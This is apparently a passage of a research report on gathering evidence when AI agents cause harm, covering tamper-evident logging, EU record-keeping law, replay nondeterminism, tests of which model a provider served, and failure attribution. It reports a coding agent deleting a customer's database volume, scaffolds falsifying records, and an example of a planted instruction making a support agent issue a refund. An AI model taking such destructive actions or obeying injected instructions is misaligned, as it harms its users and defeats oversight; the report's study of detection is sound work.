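### Why no party should keep the only record

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these limits matter by running five coding agents on 14 tasks while keeping a separate record outside each agent's scaffold. One widely used scaffold, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent refused the reply and asked for one call, but saved neither the reply nor its refusal. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, SWE-agent's records were missing tool calls the model had made, and nothing in them revealed a gap.

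The researchers also made a scaffold called aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain they had given aider verified correctly all 28 times, because it protected entries only from later alteration.

Careful reading did not reliably detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. One AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals, while another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The AI readers still identified the software fault that the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs, so a record can be useful and convincing even when it is unreliable.

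A separate recorder did far better. It logged all traffic between the scaffold and the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. Dai and colleagues compared this record with the scaffold's own to find entries that had been left out or made up. Using comparison rules fixed in advance, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so longer runs may be harder to check. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

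The model's supplier may already have a useful second record. In the same study, the supplier's stored copies of 708 model calls matched the separate record exactly. But model traffic is not enough by itself. When the researchers used software to change a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, the traffic contained the false result too. The process log revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

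The separate recorder must also be independent of the party it checks. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes anchoring agent records in a blockchain, points out that an organisation's own append-only log may reveal tampering, but outsiders must still trust that organisation.

In the PocketOS case, Anthropic, Anysphere and Railway may each hold records of the same run. None of them controls the others' records, so an investigator with access to all three could check each against the others. The investigator could use Railway's log to confirm what Cursor sent, and Anthropic's to confirm what the model had read and written before that.

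Separate records help an accuser more than a defender. Zhao shows this with a hypothetical company that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. An investigator narrows this claim to emails with attachments in one month, and compares the agent's log with the records of an authorization server and a mail gateway. All three match for one email, but for another the agent's interface recorded a confirmation when the server had issued no permission. If the server's log is complete, that second email is enough to refute the narrower claim, whereas the company would need independent evidence for every email it covers to support it.

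Missing records are harder to interpret. Another email was sent during an hour for which the server's log was lost in a storage migration. Zhao classes that email as undecidable rather than a violation, because the approval may have existed. The gateway also recorded four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth through a path that wasn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

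Separate records can also clear a party that was not at fault. *AUDITA* (2026) describes an earlier system called PeerReview, in which every computer in a network signs its messages and records them in a tamper-evident log, while other computers act as witnesses. The system links a detected fault to the faulty computer and provides evidence to refute a false accusation against one that worked correctly. A developer whose model followed its instructions would benefit from the same arrangement.

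### HANSARD's capture points and evidence tiers

Sardianos and colleagues propose building independent recorders into a multi-agent system from the start. Their design, HANSARD, captures events at five points: when an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. The recorders keep their signing keys in protected hardware, and the agents cannot give them instructions. They number the events on each channel, so if a recorder's operator later drops an entry, the gap triggers an alarm when the next entry arrives.

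Logs can cover only channels that have a recorder. Before the system goes into operation, the operator must therefore publish a sealed list of which channels it records, which it does not, and how long it will keep the records. Investigators can then distinguish evidence that has gone missing from evidence that nobody promised to collect.

The design also limits what investigators may conclude from each level of evidence:

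| Tier | Evidence | What it may support |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An account of events based on patterns in the trace | Ideas to investigate |
| E1 | A sealed trace with proof of integrity and completeness, from one recorder | A description of what the system recorded, and advice on repairs |
| E2 | The same, plus counterfactual runs with a stated margin of error | A claim about what caused the harm |
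| E3 | The same, plus confirmation from independent recorders in different organisations | A claim that names a responsible person or company |

The highest tier an investigation can reach depends on preparation before the incident. Without sealed recorders, every finding stays at E0. Nobody has reported such recorders at PocketOS, so even the delete command would be at E0. That seems too strict for a fact that both Crane and Railway accept. The tiers are more useful as a warning against naming a culprit from one party's log alone. HANSARD has no field results yet and leaves open whether anyone could afford it at full scale.

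### Provenance of models and instructions

A model's name in a log is useful only if it refers to one fixed version. Developers often offer a general name that points to the newest version, as well as dated names for fixed versions. An integrator that uses the general name may get a different model from one month to the next. On 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, without changing the model's name.

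A change log narrows down the possible causes of such a fault but may not identify the actual cause. Ezell and colleagues recount that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to produce the fault. They recommend that developers record changes to training data, feedback and learning methods for each new version, along with changes to the scaffold.

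When customers download a model, a digital signature can establish which files they received. The developer computes a fingerprint for each file and signs the list of fingerprints. Anyone with the developer's public key can then check that the files are unchanged. A signature shows who signed the files, but not whether the model is safe or which files a server was running on a given day. Customers who use a model over the internet, such as Claude, never receive the files, so they depend on the developer's own records of what was running unless special hardware can prove it.

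Software companies already use signing systems such as Sigstore to show how they built their products. *NovaFabric* argues that such systems assume a fixed sequence of steps, so they are poorly suited to AI agents, whose runs branch and are partly random. It proposes signing the record of the whole session instead.

System prompts need the same record-keeping as models, because a small edit can change a product's behaviour everywhere at once. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. A dated history of prompts that names whoever made each change can quickly settle whether an edit caused the behaviour and who made it. Without one, outsiders might have blamed the model's training.

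A component inventory combines these records in a list of each model, software library and tool in a product, with its version and supplier. Zhao argues that the inventory should also include versions of the controls around the model, such as approval steps and rules about which commands may run. Draft documentation templates from NIST, the US standards agency, cover only datasets and models and leave whole systems for later, so they have no defined place to record whether an agent needed approval, one of the open questions about PocketOS.

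### Legal duties to keep records

The EU's AI Act has the most developed general rules, but its logging duties cover only high-risk systems. These include systems used in employment, education and law enforcement, and safety components of certain regulated products. An ordinary coding assistant is not classed as high-risk, so these duties would not normally apply to a case like PocketOS.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help suppliers and users monitor the system. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. It does not mention prompts, tool results or model versions.

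Article 19 of the AI Act, as consolidated in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, which in a three-party dispute is usually the integrator. Article 18 sets a ten-year period for technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires operators to keep the logs under their control for at least six months also. Both six-month minimums apply unless data protection law provides otherwise.

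The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

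Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on their models. It must explain the model's capabilities and limitations and cover matters such as intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, input and output formats, and the type and origin of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The documentation can help show what an integrator should have known, but it does not record individual runs.

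The 2026 amendments add rules that are more useful in disputes over high-risk systems. The provider and its suppliers, including the model supplier, must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. Companies that breach these rules can be fined.

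The amendments also let the EU's AI Office order a company to retain data, but only for systems whose developer also built the underlying model and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The power does not cover a product that one company builds on another's model, unless the product is part of such a platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most of the products it leaves out.

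Technical standards may eventually specify what a log should contain. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, reached its final-draft stage on 28 August 2026, and that a European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. The European draft matters more for compliance because companies that follow an officially recognised European standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

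Rules for automated vehicles are much more specific. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. The car must record when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, when it begins an emergency manoeuvre, and when it detects a collision or a severe failure. Each entry has a time and, where relevant, a reason, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. These records are meant to show whether the driver or the system was in control. There is no comparable list for AI agents, but the equivalent events would be easy to name: when someone switched approvals on or off, when the agent asked for approval, and who answered.

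### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

A complete log of an agent's work may contain emails, medical details, passwords and business plans, so preserving it as evidence can conflict with privacy. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as part of copyright lawsuits by *The New York Times* and other publishers. The order applied even to conversations that users had chosen to delete, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuits. The general duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

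The order was broad because the publishers could not know in advance which conversations contained their articles. A dispute over a single incident usually requires far fewer records. PocketOS could have asked its suppliers to preserve one account's records for one afternoon, which would not have affected other customers.

Such a request must come quickly. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer if they violated its usage policies. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for a limited initial period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. They also recommend longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

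Companies can also keep fingerprints longer than content. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive part of each log entry and computes the chain from fingerprints of the content. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain, which can still be verified. Sardianos and colleagues propose keeping fingerprints for years, because they consider the AI Act's six months short compared with how long intrusions can go unnoticed and lawsuits can last.

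A fingerprint cannot restore a deleted text, so it helps only if somebody still has a copy. If PocketOS had saved the trace on its own machine and Anysphere had kept only fingerprints, an investigator could confirm that PocketOS's copy was genuine. If neither had kept the text, the fingerprints would prove only that some text had existed. Fingerprints of short or predictable texts also carry a privacy risk, because someone can compute the fingerprints of likely guesses and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to each text before computing its fingerprint prevents this.

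Trade secrets raise a similar problem, since a developer may refuse to disclose its model, or an integrator its system prompt. Under HANSARD, each company would publish only fingerprints of its log and disclose the entries when a legal process required it. Investigators could then authenticate an entry without seeing the model that produced it. If investigators need the model itself, Ezell and colleagues suggest supervised access at the developer's offices or through a restricted interface. These measures protect trade secrets but depend on a court, regulator or contract that can compel access.

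In tests by Dai and colleagues, the separate record needed to be only 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked, although their storage method took 2.78 times. The software consisted of about 230 lines of standard components, plus a short set of rules for each log format. These figures come from short coding tasks and exclude the work of reviewing the records or answering requests for them.

The larger obstacle may be that a detailed log can be used against the company that keeps it. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents fully. A company that expects to be blamed has little reason to pay for better evidence unless a customer, an insurer or the law requires it.

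## Re-running an AI system that does not repeat itself

To find out what an agent would have done with a different instruction or model, an investigator can re-run the recorded episode from a stored state, first unchanged and then with one thing altered. The unchanged run tests whether the method works, and with AI agents it often doesn't. Suppose an expert gave Claude Opus 4.6 the PocketOS task again and this time the agent stopped to ask for permission. Anthropic could present that as evidence that the model is sound, and PocketOS could answer that the same model had made a different random choice.

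### Why identical requests give different outputs

Much of the variation is deliberate. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every possible next token, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is the token's score, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the token with the highest score, so in theory the output should never vary. Fixing the seed, a number that determines the whole sequence of random draws, should have the same effect at higher temperatures.

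In practice, outputs vary even then because of rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

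Thinking Machines Lab found that the order changes mainly because a server processes many customers' requests together in batches of varying size, and not, as many engineers had assumed, because the parallel parts of a graphics chip (GPU) finish at unpredictable times. The small programs that do a language model's arithmetic, known as kernels, normally give the same result whenever they run on the same data, but they divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a customer can neither see nor control. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) adds that some models send each token through only part of the network, and that other requests in the batch can affect which part.

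Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

That difference is harmless in a biography, but in an agent's run, one different token can change a command, and its result changes what the model reads next. Models that reason at length are especially sensitive. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how small rounding differences in their early tokens grow into different chains of thought and affect accuracy. The number and type of GPUs also change the responses, so an expert who reruns a model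 on different hardware may get different answers.

### Serving systems with repeatable output

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The new kernels are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, the first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42.

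Anyone who runs an open model can now get repeatable output from at least two common serving systems. Thinking Machines Lab released its kernels with a working example for vLLM, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang builds on them. Researchers have since looked for methods that need less computation. The system in *LLM-42* (2026) generates text in the ordinary way, recomputes it in a fixed order and rolls back any tokens that do not match. *MarginGate* (2026) recomputes only the steps where the leading tokens have nearly equal scores. This restored repeatable output while checking 18.56% of steps for one model and 15.05% for another, though only at temperature zero.

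Customers who need to re-run a hosted model depend on what the host offers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, re-sent identical requests with the same seed to a model that another company hosted. None of the four calls they could compare reproduced the original answer, whereas all 34 calls did on a server they controlled. The sample is small, and the host may have ignored the seed without saying so.

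### What else changes after an incident

A replay also needs the original environment, which companies often repair as soon as something goes wrong. Railway's API now delays deletions, so an investigator would have to simulate the old API to reproduce the effect of the command that destroyed the PocketOS volume. If an agent read a live web page, the investigator needs the copy in the trace, because the page may have changed since.

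Restoring a database can fail without warning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place in one of their test environments, but the software kept using a version it held in memory and reported no error. They noticed the failure only because they compared fingerprints of the restored and saved data.

The model may also have changed. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) and found lasting changes at eight over 23 days. One change matched a public changelog notice that the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one of the company Mistral's models to a different Mistral model. A customer who missed the notice and replayed an old incident would have tested the wrong model. Most of the endpoints were inexpensive, so the rate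 of change may not apply to services that large developers run themselves.

### Faults in the provider's infrastructure

Output can deteriorate even when the model stays the same. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation, which blamed three overlapping faults:

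| Fault | Models and dates |
|---|---|
| A routing error sent requests to wrongly configured servers | Sonnet 4; 16% of its requests in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| A configuration error on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted the output | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted the selection of tokens | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

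Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), gives longer periods for some models. One bug affected a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact increased from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September, and Anthropic later added Opus 3 to the list of affected models.

Anthropic struggled to find the causes because each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware. The company admitted that its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

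An integrator whose product failed on 31 August might have changed nothing and logged the correct model name. If it had re-run the request in October, the request would have gone through repaired servers, and the model would probably have worked normally. Only Anthropic's routing and configuration records could have shown that the original request had reached a faulty server.

In spring 2026 the fault was in the product around the model instead. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in its agent products, including the programming agent Claude Code. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, added an instruction to keep answers short, and introduced a bug. The software should have deleted older reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour, but it did so at every later turn. As a result, the agent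 gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices.

Two unrelated experiments made this bug hard to reproduce inside Anthropic, and confirming the cause took over a week. Meanwhile, some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic was both the developer and the integrator. If two companies had filled those roles, a user who blamed the model would have blamed the developer for the integrator's bug.

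These faults probably do not explain the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic says that the changes did not affect its API and that it had fixed all three by 20 April, four days before the agent deleted the volume. Anthropic is the only source for both claims.

### How to tell whether a replay is faithful

Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce showed that a replay can pass a strict check and still be wrong. In their test environment, tools failed at random, at a rate of either 5% or 20%. A fixed script replaced the language model to remove any variation from the model. They saved 24 states partway through tasks, restored five copies of each, and confirmed by fingerprint that every copy was identical to the saved state.

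They then started the copies with the same random seed as the live run. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states but differed from the live run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one.

The saved states had left out the position in the random sequence. A seed fixes the order of the random numbers, but the live run had already used some of them when the researchers saved its state, while each copy started again from the first number. Once the researchers saved and restored the position too, every copy matched the live run. Rebuilding each state by repeating the task from the beginning worked equally well.

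The fingerprint check detected all 45 changes when the researchers deliberately altered single fields, but it could not detect this omission because the fingerprints covered only what the saved state contained. Hash-chained logs have the same weakness. Comparing final results would not have helped either, because the script retried failed tools until they worked, so every run ended with the same result.

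An expert who tells a court that a replay is faithful should therefore compare an unchanged replay with the original trace step by step and report how often the two agree. Agreement among several replays shows only that the method is consistent. Several published methods rerun agents from a saved point to explain their failures, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported how closely its replays matched the original. The other side's expert should ask how many states were compared. Even a perfect match in 24 randomly chosen states would be consistent with a true mismatch rate of up to about 14%.

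Exact replay is often impossible with a hosted model. For some claims, Pakhomov and Nijkamp require only that many replays produce the same spread of results as the live system, within a margin fixed in advance. Testing this requires many live runs, but a dispute usually concerns one. Their experiment used a script rather than a language model to make the decisions, so it leaves open how much mismatches between replays and live runs matter when a language model decides.

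### What repeated runs prove

If a failure has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it, an expert needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

runs, rounded up. The last column of the table shows how often an expert who stops after 300 runs would see no failure at all.

| True failure rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of one failure | Chance that 300 runs show none |
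|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 97% |

If 300 runs produce no failure, investigators can rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a rate just below that, an agent that handles 100,000 such tasks a day would still fail in nearly 1,000 of them.

A developer's failure to reproduce an incident is therefore weak evidence in its defence, especially if the developer does not disclose how many runs it made. The test conditions matter even more than the number of runs. The 2026 bug in Claude Code appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so any number of tests in fresh sessions would have missed it. Air accident investigators have also faced a computer fault that no test could reproduce.

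The formula does not work if the runs cannot differ. On a batch-invariant server with a fixed seed, 3,000 identical requests produce the same answer 3,000 times, which counts as one observation. An expert needs repeatable output to study one episode in detail, but has to vary the seed to estimate a failure rate.

Reproducing the failure even once is much stronger evidence, because it proves that the system can fail in that way, though not that the model is worse than its competitors. Suppose one model deletes the volume in 3 of 1,000 runs and another in none of 1,000. If both models had the same underlying failure rate, all three failures would come from the same model about a quarter of the time. An operator trying to show that a model was defective may therefore need many thousands of runs of each model.

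### Checking which model a provider served

All of these runs are useless if the hosted model is not the version in dispute. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, collecting about ten answers per prompt from each. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. The test then calculates

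D = (average similarity within the trusted sample) + (average similarity within the provider's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

If both samples come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D could get by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate D each time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released.

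An honest provider may use another temperature or add its own system prompt, so a difference does not prove that the provider swapped the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns against treating a pass as proof that the model is genuine, since the test covers only the answers in the sample. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier research which concluded that software-only tests do not reliably detect subtle substitutions.

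A newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026), tries to allow for legitimate differences. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It then finds the temperature that best fits the whole set of answers, which accounts for most of the effect of unusual settings, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. A provider that secretly sends one request in ten to a cheaper model should produce too many such answers. When calibrated for the same range of legitimate settings, model equality testing failed to detect any such substitution.

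Even so, *API-TAIL* was least likely to detect a substitute when it was the previous release of the same model, a weakness that matters in disputes. With ordinary user settings, it detected one provider's copy of that release 69% of the time but never detected the copy on the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. It also requires the weights of the claimed model (the numbers that make it up), so outsiders cannot use it on Claude.

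These tests examine what a provider serves now, but a dispute concerns a past run. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, can check a recorded output. The verifier feeds the recorded text to a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the same seed would have selected at each point. If the provider ran the model correctly, more than 98% of the tokens match, and the mismatches occur where high-scoring tokens were nearly tied. The method requires the model's weights and the seed. If the log lacks the seed, a cruder measure can detect some faults but needs about five to ten times as many samples.

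Token-DiFR might have helped with Anthropic's 2025 faults, since it can detect simulated errors in token selection. But Karvonen and colleagues needed between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect subtle changes reliably, so a short output may not be enough. For one model, the smallest errors were also hard to detect when the verifier's hardware differed from the provider's.

Customers of a closed model cannot access its weights, but they can monitor it for changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the provider reported for the first token of the reply. They monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found likely changes, including nine across 14 endpoints at the provider Fireworks. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that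 gives access to many providers, report these probabilities.

The later method that detected the eight changes at 53 endpoints needs only the model's replies. It looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token, so the model alternates between them even at temperature zero. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the two tokens stops appearing.

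The table gives the reported accuracy of each method. An AUC score of 1 means the method perfectly separates changed models from unchanged ones, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

| Method | What the tester needs | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing, by Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy | Median detection rate of 77.4% with 5% false alarms |
| *API-TAIL* | The model's weights and 200 answers | At most 6.9% false alarms at 26 honest endpoints; detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings |
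| Token-DiFR, by Karvonen and colleagues | The weights, the seed and the recorded output | AUC above 0.999 for a heavily compressed model, within 300 tokens |
| Log probability tracking | Token probabilities from before and after | AUC of 0.915 on small changes, against 0.670 for model equality testing |
| Near-tied prompts | Replies from before and after | AUC of 0.9 on small changes |

The last two methods show that something changed, but not what changed or whether it made a harmful action more likely. They also require measurements from before the incident, which hourly checks with near-tied prompts could provide for an average of $0.52 a year per endpoint. An operator with these measurements could at least show that the model had changed shortly before its agent failed, and then ask the provider to explain the change.

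## Experiments that locate the failing step or component

In most published methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure, a person or, more often, another language model reads the trace and names the step that went wrong, without rerunning the system. Any party to a dispute could do this in an afternoon, but the answers are often wrong. Changing one decision or component and running the system again gives better evidence.

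### Reading the transcript

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, set the pattern for testing such judges. It contains 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which agents with different roles, such as planning and web search, share a task. Each run is labeled with the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive error. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition of a decisive error as an action that, if replaced with a correct one before running the system on from there, would have turned failure into success. The earliest such action gets the label. Applying this definition directly would mean rerunning the system, but the judges only read the record of the failed run.

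In 2025 the judges named the right agent about half the time and the right step far less often. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best accuracy for steps was 14.2%. That was little better than chance, since Jin and colleagues found that random guessing finds the right step in 16% of the shorter transcripts and 6% of the longer ones.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on part of the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the short transcripts, which average nine steps. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the long transcripts, which average 29 steps, finding the right step in 39.3%. That score is consistent with 11 correct answers out of 28, so the true rate could be from about 24% to 58%. Claude Opus 5 named the right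 agent in 82.1% of the long transcripts. But the agents in these systems are usually roles within one product, so naming the right agent does not yet show which company is responsible.

Attribution is difficult partly because Who&When transcripts contain what each agent wrote but not what it had read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures of three agent systems, with the full input to every step, the tool logs and the system's configuration. Their best judge that only read these traces identified the responsible component in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. When the researchers removed the inputs and configuration, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. A company that discloses only its agent's outputs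 therefore withholds much of what an expert needs to locate the failure.

Early mistakes are especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, a judge found 8% of the decisive errors that occurred in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may look reasonable until later steps fail.

Expert labels are not entirely reliable either. Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps before they discussed uncertain cases. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

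The two benchmarks also apply different rules to the same facts. If one agent invents a fact and a checker fails to catch it, the Who&When definition selects the agent that invented it. Chen and colleagues select the checker if catching such errors was its job, because until then the system could have recovered. At PocketOS, the Who&When rule would probably select a decision by the model, while Chen and colleagues' rule could select Cursor's guardrail if Anysphere had meant it to stop such commands. An expert who names "the decisive step" should say which rule they used, since the choice can move responsibility from the developer to the integrator.

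### Planted errors and natural failures

Researchers can avoid disputed labels by creating the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to Who&When, replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then introduced an error at a known step. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 existing benchmarks.

Jin and colleagues tested three language models as judges on all three benchmarks, along with their own method, ReCast. ReCast feeds the transcript to a language model and trains a small network to recognise faulty steps from the model's internal activity. The table shows the percentage of failures in which each approach picked the labelled step. The third column gives the best result among the three prompted models.

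| Failures | Random choice | Best prompted model | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short | 16.4 | 32.3 | 45.4 |
| Who&When, long | 5.8 | 21.3 | 33.3 |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent system | 12.6 | 29.4 | 35.7 |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One system | 5.9 | 18.9 | 27.0 |
| Who&When Pro, text tasks | 25.7 | 63.6 | 91.4 |

The result in the last row may not be good enough for court, because ReCast had trained on other planted errors from the same benchmark. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that planted errors can be recognisable without any understanding of the run. They gave a simple word-based classifier one step at a time, so it could not compare a step with anything before or after it. In one agent system, it picked the planted error in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, which could see the whole run, found 58.8%. In another system, the classifier found 95.2%.

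A judge trained on such data can learn to rely on the wrong cue. In the system with 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error. Xu and Gao trained four judges on these runs, and all scored at least 99.7%. When they filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the same judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

On a benchmark that mixes planted and natural errors, another word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3% overall. The classifier was right on 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Part of the gap may come from the different tasks in the two groups. Errors in real disputes are not planted, so a party relying on an attribution tool should report the tool's accuracy on natural failures in similar products.

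### Suspects missing from the transcript

A judge that chooses from a list of agents or steps cannot name a component missing from that list. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the scaffold crashed in 26 of the 58 long Who&When runs. In 25 of those 26, the scaffold's fallback routine, not an agent, produced the final answer. The benchmark labels the coordinating agent as responsible in four of these 25 runs and another agent, mostly the web browser, in the other 21. Judges that matched those labels were scored as correct but may have missed the main fault.

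The software between a model and its tools can also change a command before it runs. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), human reviewers traced 56 of 102 failures to this software. A language model that read the whole transcript attributed 97 of the 102 to the model issuing the commands, so it was wrong about at least 51 of the 56. In a commercial dispute, that error would shift blame from the integrator, which usually supplies this software, to the developer.

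### Redrawing one decision

Instead of reading the record of a run, investigators can intervene in it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund command only carried out the earlier decision, but someone reading the record might pick it as the failing step because that is where the money left.

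Shah's software tests each step in turn:

1. It keeps every action before the chosen step as recorded.
2. It gives the same model the same input and lets it make that decision again.
3. It lets the agent continue from there to the end and records whether the harm occurs.
4. It repeats this many times and compares the failure rate with the original outcome.

Because the later steps also run again, an early step that did not cause the failure can appear to matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent follows the planted instruction 60% of the time and always issues the refund once it has decided to.

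| Step redrawn | Bad refunds in 100 new runs |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60 |
| Decide to refund | 60 |
| Issue the refund | 100 |
| Write the confirmation | 100 |

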